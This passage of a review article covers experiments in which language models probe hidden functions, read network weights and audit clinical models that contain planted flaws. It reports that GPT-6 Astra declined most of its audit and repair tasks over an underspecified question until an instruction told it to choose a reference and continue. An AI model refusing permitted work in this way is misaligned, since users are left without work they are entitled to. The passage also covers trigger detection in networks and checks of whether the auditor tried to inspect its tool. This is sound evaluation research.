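*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its two test worlds, AlienCode, is a small programming language with an incorrect manual. For example, the number 100 prints as 127, and one command counts list positions from one although the manual says zero. There are 31 such rules to discover. A system gets the manual and ten worked examples, then has four rounds to run its own programs. After that, it must write programs for 70 new tasks without running anything.

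In one control, the system received the queries from its own best run one at a time and could comment on the results, but couldn't choose what to try next. In another, every system received the same programs, which the researchers had generated at random from templates. The second row of the table shows the median of the ten systems' scores, after averaging each system's score over its three runs.

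| Source of the queries | Median score of the ten systems |
|---|---|
| The system's own choice, best of three runs | 67.4% |
| The system's own choice, average of three runs | 43.0% |
| Replay of the best run | 41.2% |
| Fixed programs, the same for every system | 5.7% |

Any benefit from letting a system choose its own queries is probably much smaller than the 26-point difference Zhang and colleagues found. They compare 67.4% for systems that chose their queries with 41.2% for a replay of queries already chosen, and conclude that exploration works best when the system designs its own experiments. But the first figure comes from the best of three runs and the second from a single run, and scores varied widely between runs. Kimi K3 scored between 5.7% and 79.0% in its three runs. The average run scored about the same as the replay. Choosing may still help, since the replay had the advantage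 of using queries from the best run.

The gap between 41.2% and 5.7% is more convincing, because each system had one run in each condition. Results were similar in the other test world, AlienLogic, where the systems had to discover altered rules of logical proof. They scored almost the same with replayed queries as with queries they chose themselves, but a median of 22 points higher with replayed queries than with fixed ones. For these newer systems, which queries they see seems to matter much more than who picked them.

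The systems also stated the rules they had found, but the accuracy of these statements didn't always match their success on tasks. In AlienCode, they solved only 73.4% of tasks for which they had stated every necessary rule correctly, yet still solved 34.6% of tasks that required a rule they had stated incorrectly.

Neither world is much like a regression model. One wrong rule can make a program's output entirely wrong, whereas a slightly wrong slope usually changes a prediction only a little.

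### Whether the next query depends on the last answer

A reader can choose its own queries and still ignore the outputs. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction* with their ORACLE benchmark, which contains 96 black boxes of six types: programs, logic circuits, physical systems, ciphers, puzzles and game opponents. Of 32 model configurations, 19 passed an entry test. For most types, the reader gets 10 or 20 queries and then has to predict the outputs for new inputs.

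OpenAI's o3 was the best reader overall, scoring more than 70% on most of the easy types and about 40% on most of the hard ones. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues withheld all answers until the reader had made its last query. Three strong readers scored almost the same on circuits and ciphers as when they got each answer immediately, which suggests that they were not using the answers to choose their queries.

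In the transcript for one circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini switched on inputs one at a time and tried only one pair. It then got every test question wrong. Varying one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations, which matter most in this setting.

Queries planned in advance are sometimes enough. Five suitable homes determine the linear house-price model from the opening section, whatever prices it returns. Crossing points are a better test of whether a reader adapts, because eleven queries that repeatedly halve the interval locate a crossing about fifty times more precisely than eleven evenly spaced queries.

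ORACLE's physical systems are the part of it most like a regression model. The reader enters a time and gets the coordinates of moving objects. Time is the only feature, though. Extra queries hardly helped, which Yin and colleagues attribute mainly to the readers' poor arithmetic.

### When queries confirm a wrong guess

BBQ-Bench, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, has 20 hidden functions, half on numbers and half on strings. The reader can run Python and keeps its ideas in short notes between rounds. After each round it predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs, and it solves the task if all the predictions are right. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks, more than twelve first-year MIT students solved on average.

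Four of the numeric functions could be parts of a regression model: 3a − 10b + 5c, 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3, ab + c², and a rule that returns 1 when x is above 58 and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro solved the first in three queries and the second in four. For the threshold rule, it noticed that the output never fell as x increased, so it searched by halving the interval. This search is the clearest example of a language model using the right strategy to find a crossing point.

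Three queries are just enough to calculate three coefficients, so Gemini 3 Pro had to assume that the function was linear and had no intercept. That was reasonable for a puzzle with whole-number coefficients, but it would be risky with a fitted model. Any three independent rows give three coefficients that fit those rows perfectly, even if the model has an intercept, a bend or an interaction. Detecting any of these takes at least one more query.

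Weaker readers often stuck with an early wrong guess. One function shifted each letter along the alphabet by an amount that depended on the letter's alphabetical rank within the string. GPT-4.1 queried only strings whose letters were in alphabetical order, and concluded that the amount depended on the letter's position. In such strings, rank and position are the same, so every further query seemed to confirm the guess. When it later tried an unsorted string, it missed the contradiction. A reader of f that always set x₃ to −1 would make the same kind of mistake, because every query would show x₂ lowering the output.

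More data seemed to make GPT-4.1 worse at this task. With only the examples supplied at the start, it found the function in 13 of 200 attempts. In ten runs with queries, it had 182 chances to guess and was right four times. Dropping the notes between rounds did not help, so Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the additional data. This is consistent with GPT-4o, which did not benefit from more than ten passive examples.

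Readers could also learn from the test itself. GPT-5.1 had been considering repeated letters but switched to the correct rule when it saw that many test inputs contained "ab". An examiner can prevent this by showing the test inputs only after the last query.

### Poor queries or poor use of them

If a reader fails, we want to know whether it collected too little evidence or misread what it had. Menaged, Lior and colleagues found a practical way to tell these apart in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (2026). Their hidden objects are finite automata, simple machines that read a string letter by letter, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string. The reader can ask whether the hidden automaton accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete automaton, and if the proposal is wrong, it receives a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

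Two classic algorithms for this problem, L* and TTT, solved every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85% of the automata with four or five states, but no language model solved more than 25% of those with eight or nine. On the larger automata it solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 46% more queries than TTT.

For each failure, Menaged and colleagues gave the reader's queries and the answers it received to three standard programs that learn automata from fixed examples. If any program recovered the right automaton, the reader had collected enough evidence but failed to use it. If none did, Menaged and colleagues attributed the failure to the queries. All six language models failed in both ways, but poor queries were the main problem for the weaker ones.

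The same check would work for a regression model. An examiner could fit a small tree and an additive model to the rows the reader queried and see whether either gives the right crossing point. If either does, the reader had enough data. If neither does, the reader may still have had enough, because a different method might have succeeded.

Readers also wasted more queries as the runs got longer. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent language model used roughly 20% of its queries to ask for answers that followed from earlier ones. Such waste would be harder to measure with a regression model, because its earlier outputs don't determine a new one unless the reader assumes something about the model's form. An auditor also has no one to confirm that a proposed formula is completely right, and so has to search for a row where the formula and the model disagree.

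More recent models still often fail to work out how hidden machines behave. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment on the pins of a hidden circuit and try to rebuild it. Claude Opus 5.5 fully rebuilt the circuit in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20. Half of GPT-6 Astra's trials took more than five hours.

### Functions that resemble a regression model

FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, includes real fitted models, which the newer tests lack. Its 1,000 numeric functions each take a number between −128 and 128 and return another, and 15% of them are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula. These networks have only one input, so they can't test whether a language model finds interactions or rules out features that have no effect. Most of the other functions are standard formulas, some with noise or an interval where the usual pattern doesn't hold.

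The reader had to write code that reproduced the function, and passed if the code's mean squared error was less than 10% of the function's mean square. GPT-4 passed on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12% and two versions of Llama 2 on 1% or less. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the descriptions captured a function's overall behavior but missed local details, such as an interval with different outputs.

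For example, in one of their transcripts, the function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 in a smooth step centred on x = 5.7. GPT-4 queried a few distant points and then every whole number from −50 to 50, which was more than enough to locate the step. The output was 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6. But the code GPT-4 wrote puts the fall between x = −6 and x = 0. It returns 0.7 at x = 0, where GPT-4 had already seen an output of 9.7.

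The code would still pass, because it is wrong only on a short part of the range and its mean squared error is about 4% of the function's mean square. A crossing-point question would have exposed the mistake, since the function reaches 5.2 at x = 5.7 but GPT-4's code reaches it at about x = −1.8.

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden functions most like a tabular regression model. Each function takes six numbers between −1 and 1, but its output depends on only three of them, through a smooth formula with interactions. An agent has eight queries per function and can run code to fit a predictor. On the paper's scale, always guessing the average scores about 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Working alone, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.629. If its error was the same for every function, its predictions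 explained about 41% of the variance.

Eight queries are very few for this task, since a starting row and one change to each of the six features already use seven. The choice of values also matters. In the example that Eichhorn and colleagues print, the features appear only as squares, so moving a feature from −1 to 1 doesn't change the output. An agent that tested each feature only at the two ends of its range would conclude that none of the six had any effect. Without a comparison to a standard fitting method that uses the same eight rows, we can't tell how much of the low score is due to the agent.

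None of these benchmarks includes direct questions about sensitivity, crossing points and monotonicity, and no published study seems to have put all three kinds of question to a reader that can only query the model. Singh and colleagues ask about sensitivities and crossing points, but their reader works from a written description. Liu and Yang restrict their reader to querying fitted clinical models, but ask it to audit them for planted flaws.

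## Whether seeing the weights helps a reader that can calculate

A neural network's weights determine every output it can produce, so a reader that can only query the network seems to lack the most complete description of it. How much the reader loses depends on whether language models can make sense of raw weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that they can. GPT-6 Astra received the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, with no tools, and correctly identified the game as Breakout. The paper also reported that Astra had improved a small language model's mathematics by editing that model's weights.

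The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the report combined two different abilities. Astra read raw weights without writing code or running the network in only three of the experiments, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. It could write Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the mathematics experiment it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The results therefore did not show how much Astra had read from the weights and how much it had computed with them.

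### What readers get from raw weights

Naming the game takes little calculation. Each input of the game networks stands for one labelled kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to calculate the size of the weights leaving each cell. A heatmap of these sizes shows where the player can be, which in Breakout is a row along the bottom.

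Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, so they had been using the weights. Astra did less well on three games that the team had built and trained networks for. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them, when the player actually hits them with the "do nothing" action. The equivalent for a regression model would be knowing which features matter but not how they affect the output.

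Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit in Claude Opus 5.5. He gave it all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each. It had no tools and was not told the names of the datasets or classes. It was good at arithmetic on only a few numbers. For example, some layers store a running variance that starts at 1 and, if the data vary little, shrinks by about 10% at each training step. Opus 5.5 saw values near 0.9³ = 0.729 and inferred that Ahmed had stopped training after about three steps.

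Opus 5.5 relied on well-known datasets to interpret the outputs. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 correctly grouped these four, but it labelled them by the usual order, calling automobile and truck "deer" and "horse". All its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also identified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

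Most of these results come from single runs. Ahmed concedes that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible, so his explanation, local arithmetic plus familiar datasets, applies to readers without a calculator. A table with familiar column names would encourage the same mistake.

### Planting an effect and checking whether the reader found it

Liu and Yang kept reading and computing apart in *Computation, not weight access*. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict the log-odds of death within a month. Most of the networks had ten clinical features and ten invented laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, which ranged from 0 to 10. The simulated risk included one of two planted effects, at full or half strength, or neither. At full strength they were:

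threshold: 0.9 × max(0, l₃ − 6)

interaction: 1.6 × s(l₅) × s(l₈), where s(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(l − 5)))

The function s is close to 0 below 3 and close to 1 above 7, so the interaction raises the risk only if both values are high. Training can weaken or remove a planted effect, so Liu and Yang used a network only if the effect kept at least half of its planted strength.

The reader had to explain the network and write a surrogate made of straight lines, products and hinges such as max(0, l₃ − 6). A program then measured the planted effect in both the surrogate and the network on the same 5,000 rows. For the threshold, it measured how much more the prediction rose when l₃ went from 5 to 9 than when it went from 1 to 5. The planted formula gives 2.7 − 0 = 2.7, and any straight line gives zero. For the interaction, the program compared the effect of raising l₅ from 2 to 8 when l₈ was 2 with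 the same effect when l₈ was 8. The formula gives a difference of about 1.58, and any additive surrogate gives zero.

Liu and Yang counted an effect as recovered if its strength in the surrogate had the right sign and was at least half its strength in the network. In a network without a planted effect, a surrogate strength of 0.5 or more at either place counted as a false alarm. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the network's log-odds that the surrogate reproduced. R² is negative if the surrogate predicts the log-odds less accurately than a constant would.

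The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra recovered the effect. The runs without tools used a one-sentence instruction to answer the user's request. In the column for those runs, the rows for 353 weights include the half-strength effects. A dash marks a combination that Liu and Yang did not run.

| Weights in the network | Planted effect | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
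|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Threshold | 6 of 6 | – | – |
| 353 | Interaction | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | Threshold | 2 of 3 | – | – |
| 1,217 | Interaction | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| 2,817 | Either | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | Threshold | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3,457 | Interaction | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 11,009 | Either | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | Either | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With a calculator, Astra recovered the effect in all 39 runs and did not report it in any of 21 runs on networks that lacked it. The effect in its surrogates was 0.85 to 1.11 times as strong as in the network. The 39 runs cover only nine networks, all from the same simulation, so they are better evidence that the result is repeatable than that it would hold for other networks.

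The counts overstate how well the tool-free runs did at 3,457 weights, because the rule for recovery has no upper limit. The one surrogate that passed for the interaction made it 2.39 times too strong. Each tool-free run took 23 to 62 minutes, while runs with the calculator took a median of 13 minutes and 7 to 15 calls. With the calculator, three other GPT-6 models measured the interaction about as accurately as Astra, each in a single run per task.

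A faithful surrogate also reproduces relationships that the network learned but that are absent from the simulation. In networks without a planted effect, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run, most of them changes of 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds over a laboratory value's whole range. The networks did contain these relationships, and Astra gave their sizes correctly, but nothing in the simulated risk corresponded to them. Retraining doesn't reliably show which relationships are spurious. Three networks trained on resampled versions of the same patients all had a negative interaction between l₃ and l₁₀ that the simulation did not contain.

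### One slope for the whole network

Astra's replies explain the failures without tools. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it worked out the network's slopes at a single point (age 60, every laboratory value at 5, every yes-or-no feature at one half) and extended them as straight lines. The slopes were correct at that point but predicted the rest of the range poorly. The planted interaction rises there by 0.4 per unit of l₅ and 0.4 per unit of l₈. Extending those slopes to l₅ = l₈ = 10 gives a rise of 4.0, but the formula's true rise is 1.2. Extending them to zero gives a fall of 4.0, but the true fall is 0.4. A linear surrogate also scores exactly zero for the interaction because it has no product term.

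Depth as well as size may explain why 3,457 weights were harder than 353. With 20 inputs, 353 weights fit one hidden layer of 16 units: 320 weights into the layer, 16 out of it and 17 constants. No single layer gives 1,217 or 3,457, so those networks must have at least two. In a single layer, each unit adds its own curve to the output, and a reader can work through the units one at a time. With a second layer, the reader has to combine the curves and apply another nonlinear function to the result. The comparison without tools doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size, and with the calculator neither made any difference.

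Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, ran into a similar obstacle when they trained a reader, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to simulate tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights. The reader learned to multiply a row of weights by a list of inputs and add up the results. But when it had to reproduce two layers with a nonlinear function between them in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, about the same as the 45.1% achieved by a program that ignores those layers' weights.

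Kabra and colleagues then had the reader compute only the weighted sums, in five separate passes, and used ordinary code for the remaining steps. Accuracy on unfamiliar networks rose to 99%. The reader could read the weights but could not carry out the calculations in sequence, which is also the most likely reason that Astra resorted to a single slope. This is not a practical way to run a network, because ordinary code already computes weighted sums exactly.

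On very small networks, Astra did work out the function without tools. Liu and Yang rewrote two networks of 105 weights by changing the order of the hidden units and reversing the signs of half of them. This leaves every output the same, because the units use the function tanh, for which

v × tanh(w × x + b) = (−v) × tanh(−w × x − b)

Astra found the same effects as before, with almost the same strengths (2.44 compared with 2.35 in one network, and 1.71 compared with 1.72 in the other). If it had only recognised a familiar arrangement of numbers, its answer should have changed. This is a stronger test than shuffling, which destroys the function as well as the arrangement.

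### When weights could still be worth having

On the networks of 3,457 and 38,401 weights, Astra did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. Three things limit what this result shows. The calculator with the weights also included the prediction function, so Astra could ignore the weights. Astra's scores were close to perfect in both cases, which left little room for the weights to help. The planted effects were also broad enough that even a few dozen random queries would land in the relevant region. The threshold acts over 40% of the range of l₃, and l₅ and l₈ are both above 5 in a quarter of patients.

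Narrow flaws are harder to find with queries. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention, and planted flaws in them through the training data. Claude Opus 5.5 received a written protocol and the weights, but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 in which training had hidden a rule or shifted a threshold.

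In three of those networks the spinal cord threshold was wrong by 3 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose). Opus 5.5 found the error by calculating where a single hidden unit switches on. The unit computes roughly w × d/10 + b, where d is how many gray the requested limit falls short of what is achievable, so it switches on at d = −10b/w. If w = 1 and b = −0.26, it switches on at 2.6 Gy, but the protocol calls for zero. Once the reader has identified the right unit, it needs one division instead of a series of queries. But a short program found the same three errors by calculating this number for every such unit.

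Querying a network worked about as well as reading its weights for finding these flaws. Nusrat and Nusrat let Opus 5.5 send up to 150 requests to a network without seeing its weights. It found the flaw in all five of the networks it tested that had a hidden rule or shifted threshold, taking two to three minutes on each. Liu and Yang describe this reader as worse than the one with the weights, but the detection counts don't show that. Its descriptions were less exact, though. Tests fully confirmed 5 of its 11 claims, compared with 32 of the 38 claims that language models made from weights.

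The exception was a hidden trigger that made three networks accept requests with a missing structure if the tumour volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. If requests are spread evenly over the allowed ranges, about one in 400 meets both conditions, so 150 random requests have less than a one-in-three chance of including one that does. Opus 5.5 found the trigger in one of the three networks from the weights, and in a different one from queries. Working from the weights, it also correctly reported no fault in only two of five healthy networks without being forced to answer.

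Kabra and colleagues' trained reader was better at detecting triggers, though in different networks. They had trained it only on harmless defects, such as inactive units, but it still gave a network with a standard trigger a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. At the setting that caught 94% of these triggers, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. Weights would be most likely to show an advantage over queries on a flaw this narrow when the reader has a calculator, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

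Nusrat and Nusrat point out that verification programs can prove that a small network follows an exactly stated rule, or find an input for which it doesn't. A reader whose calculator holds the weights could also, in principle, prove that a network is monotone, which queries alone can't do. However, Liu and Yang did not ask for proofs.

They also did not test a reader that has the weights and a calculator but may not run the network. Goworek and colleagues did, but their network was unusual. Astra had written it from the rules of Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated it into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Ordinary training makes nearly all the weights nonzero, so this result may not hold for fitted models.

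### When the reader refuses to answer

Besides describing networks, Astra had to audit and repair them. Liu and Yang trained a network of 209 weights on records in which many deaths of women farmers over 65 were missing. For this group, about 4% of patients, the network's predicted log-odds were 1.60 lower than those of a network trained on complete records. In the audit prompt, Liu and Yang asked Astra for groups whose predicted risk was higher or lower than their other characteristics implied. In the repair prompts, they asked it to correct the weights.

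Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs when it had the one-sentence instruction, the weights in the prompt and no tools. Its stated reason was that the question about groups has no definite answer, because the phrase "implied by their other characteristics" needs a reference and the prompt didn't include one.

The argument is sound, as a small example shows. Suppose a model assigns log-odds of −1.6 to women farmers and 0 to male farmers, women who don't farm and men who don't farm. Compared with the other three groups, the log-odds for women farmers are 1.6 too low. The additive model that best fits the four groups, with equal weight on each, predicts −1.2 for women farmers and 0.4 for men who don't farm. Compared with those predictions, the log-odds for both groups are 0.4 too low. The choice of reference therefore changes both the size of the distortion and which groups it affects.

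That still doesn't justify an empty reply, since a human auditor would pick a reference, name it and carry on. Liu and Yang wrote a longer instruction that told Astra to do this whenever a request left something open: "choose the most defensible option, name it in one line, and continue". With the prompts unchanged, Astra declined none of 24 audits and repairs. Still without tools, it found the women farmers in two of three runs and raised no false alarm on the network trained on complete records, so the refusals had concealed an ability that was real but unreliable. The longer instruction made less difference on reading tasks. At 3,457 weights, Astra recovered the planted effect in four of six runs under either instruction.

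Under the one-sentence instruction, Astra declined all six audits when the prompt stated no reference, and three of six when the prompt named the network's additive part as the reference. The missing reference was therefore only part of the reason Astra refused.

The stated reference also caused a problem with the grading. On the network trained on complete records, all five runs that answered with a stated reference raised a false alarm, each time about patients with a very low laboratory value. Liu and Yang note that the network does depart from its additive part for those patients. Astra was therefore marked wrong for reporting a true departure from the reference it had been given, which lends support to its complaint about the question. A refusal counted as no false alarm, so a reader that declines every audit gets a perfect false-alarm score on healthy networks unless the examiner counts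 refusals separately.

Pressing Astra for an answer caused problems in the repairs. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds of women farmers over 65 by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged. No continuous network can do this, because it has to treat patients just above and just below 65 almost alike. Astra declined under the one-sentence instruction, but under the longer one it chose to minimize the largest error for any patient and added 0.8 to everyone. That is the best solution by this criterion, since one side of the age limit needs 1.6 and the other needs 0, but it is useless as a repair. The longer instruction also told Astra not to add statements about what can't be proven, though an auditor would often want that information.

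### What a short program can do

With the calculator and the longer instruction, Astra found the women farmers in all six audits, three with the weights and three with predictions only. It chose its own reference, an additive model fitted to invented patients with evenly balanced characteristics. Liu and Yang scored each reported group by dividing the number of patients it shared with the true group by the number in either group. They required a score of at least 0.5, and Astra scored 0.995 or higher every time. It raised one false alarm in six audits of the network trained on complete records, with a shift of 0.53, just over the limit of 0.5.

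Liu and Yang gave the same job to two programs without a language model. Both fitted an additive model to the network's predictions for the same kind of balanced population, then looked for groups in which the predictions differed from the additive model's. One program tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions with an optional age limit. In less than a second, it found women farmers over 70, which scored 0.53. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, two of the other language models, also put the limit at 70, and GPT-6 Luna missed the group. The other program used a small regression tree and also missed the group, selecting patients with extreme laboratory values instead. Neither program raised a false alarm.

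Liu and Yang knew what kind of group they had planted when they decided what the successful program should search for. Astra had to work out the kind of group itself, and it placed the age limit more accurately than the program did. The regression tree's failure shows that choosing a suitable search is part of the task, even for someone who can write the code.

Repair is the only one of these tasks that requires the weights, and a program did slightly better at it than Astra. Liu and Yang told Astra which group to correct and gave it a tolerance. Using the calculator, Astra raised the group's log-odds by 1.48 to 1.49, short of the 1.6 target, and changed other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average, which exceeded the tolerance. A program that turned one hidden unit into a switch for the group raised the group's log-odds by 1.51 and changed other patients' by 0.13, in 0.2 seconds.

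All of these networks are smooth and learned from simulated patients, with coefficients that Liu and Yang set by hand. Boosted trees could be harder to describe from queries because they have many small steps. Real records could contain flaws with a less simple form, so Liu and Yang also audited models trained on real patients.

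## A blinded audit of clinical models by queries alone

The real patients came from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin in 19,435 people with acute stroke between 1991 and 1996. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) reports that they were treated in 36 countries, that more than a quarter were over 80, and that none received clot-dissolving drugs. Liu and Yang used 25 items recorded when each patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict two outcomes at six months: death, and either death or dependency on other people. They trained the models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and set aside the 7,686 who joined later.

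For each outcome they fitted four models: a logistic regression with curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke; an explainable boosting machine with up to ten interactions; gradient-boosted trees; and a neural network. All eight models were about equally accurate. In pairs of later patients where only one had the outcome, each model gave that patient the higher risk about 79% of the time.

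### Planting one flaw in each copy

Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and added a different kind of flaw to each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

| Flaw | What it adds to the log-odds | Example | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their visual field | Do these features interact? |
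| Reversed risk factor | −2 × (f(x) − f(x_ref)) | Drowsiness | Does the output rise with this feature? |
| Abrupt step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut point | +1.0 above age 69 | Where does the output change? |

In the formula for a reversal, x_ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, which is "no" for a yes-or-no factor and the median for age. Suppose the clean model gives a drowsy patient log-odds of 0.5 and would give the same patient −1.0 if alert, so drowsiness adds 1.5. The flawed copy returns 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −2.5 for the drowsy patient, which is 1.5 below the alert score of −1.0 instead of 1.5 above it.

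Two queries can expose such a reversal, just as they can refute monotonicity. A downward step also breaks monotonicity. For example, one copy subtracts 1.0 above age 78, so its predicted risk drops between 78 and 79. But finding a step is harder than answering a crossing-point question, because nobody tells the reader which feature to vary or that there is anything to find.

Real clinical models contain similar oddities. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that the risk of death among pneumonia patients rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. They attribute such steps to treatments that start at round-number thresholds. Treatment also explains the reversed effect of asthma described in the opening section. The flaws in Liu and Yang's study have no such cause, because a program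 chose them at random.

### Keeping the reader blind

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. The prompt described the inputs, the outcome, the patients and the kind of model, but did not mention planted flaws. It was the same for a clean model and its three flawed copies. GPT-6 Astra saw no patient records, so it had to invent every row it sent to the prediction function.

The tool added the flaw to the model's output before returning it. While checking the tool before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that its error messages showed the tool's own code, including the part that added the flaw, so a reader could have discovered the whole design through a typing mistake. They cut the messages down to the reader's own code and the last line of the error. They also made the tool check the shape of the input first, so that a flawed copy would respond to a faulty call exactly as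 the clean model did.

Afterwards a program searched the code of every call for attempts to look inside the tool or the model. It found none among the 1,219 calls in the main runs. In six extra runs, where the reader also had the weights of the two clean neural networks, it flagged four calls, but these were only attempts to loop over the weights.

Each reply had to end with a block of data in a fixed format, so that a program could grade it:

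- a surrogate for the model, made of straight lines, hinges and products, as in Liu and Yang's simulation study;
- a list of problems, each of them a subgroup with its conditions and the size of the error, an input whose effect has the wrong direction, or a step with its input, position and size;
- a list of unexpected relationships, each with the probability that it would also hold in the later patients.

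Liu and Yang fixed the grading rules before the first run. A reported subgroup had to have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the planted one, as in the simulation study, and a reported shift of −0.5 or lower. For a reversal, the reader only had to name the factor. For a step, it had to give the right input and direction, and its cut had to be within 10% of the input's usual range from the true cut. If blood pressure usually runs from 110 to 220 mmHg, the cut could be up to 11 mmHg off.

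These rules are fairly lenient and don't limit the length of the list, so a reader could have found every reversal by reporting a problem with every input.

### Faithful surrogates with 128 terms

The reader's surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds for the later patients with a mean R² of 0.976. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a standard surrogate with smooth curves for the three continuous inputs, a linear term for each other input and two interactions. Its mean R² was 0.959. The table also shows the average error in log-odds.

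| Model | R², reader | R², analyst | Average error, reader | Average error, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

An error of 0.126 changes a risk of 50% by about 3 percentage points, and the neural networks' average error of 0.269 changes it by nearly 7. The networks were harder to describe than the trees, which Liu and Yang had expected to be the hardest. A neural network can combine any number of inputs, while the surrogate can multiply only two at a time. Seeing the weights made little difference. The mean R² for the two clean networks was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

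The analyst had the advantage of fitting the standard surrogate to the model's outputs for real training patients, while the reader had only invented patients. But the reader's surrogates had the advantage of being longer, with a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products, compared with the analyst's 42 terms and only two interactions. The comparison therefore shows that the reader found interactions that a routine formula leaves out, but not that it would beat an analyst who was allowed as many terms.

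Some of the length comes from the format. A hinge can bend a line but can't make it jump, so a step takes two of them:

max(age − 69, 0) − max(age − 70, 0)

The two hinges combine to give 0 up to age 69 and 1 from age 70. Because the trial recorded age in whole years, they reproduce the planted step exactly for every patient. But boosted trees and explainable boosting machines consist entirely of steps, and at two terms per step, the number of terms grows quickly. Nobody could follow 128 terms in Lipton's "reasonable time", so the surrogate is useful mainly to someone who can run it.

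A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss the flaw. The analyst's formula has almost the same form as the logistic regressions, but it has no term for a subgroup such as patients with both a visuospatial disorder and a large stroke at the front of the brain. Liu and Yang lowered the predictions for this group in one copy, yet the formula's R² was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, flawed or clean. A hospital that accepted a description because it accounted for 97% of the variation could overlook an error affecting one patient in nine.

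### Finding 23 of the 24 flaws

The reader found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It found every subgroup and step, and seven of the eight reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem listed, so long lists of problems don't explain this success.

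All three runs missed the reversal of visuospatial disorder in the logistic regression for death, which was the smallest reversal. The disorder raised the log-odds by 0.29 on average in the clean model, while the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. The reader may have failed to notice the reversed effect, or measured it and treated a small negative effect as unremarkable in a model that already accounts for seven other neurological deficits. The sign of that input in the three surrogates would show which happened, but Liu and Yang don't report it.

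The size of a reversal's effect mattered much more for detection than the number of patients it affected. The reader found the reversal for unconsciousness in all three runs, although it changed the predictions for only 1% of the training patients, by 3.85 in log-odds on average. Anyone comparing predictions with outcomes would have few such patients to learn from, but a reader with query access can invent as many as it needs. This is probably the clearest advantage of being able to choose the rows in an audit.

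### A script that knew what to look for

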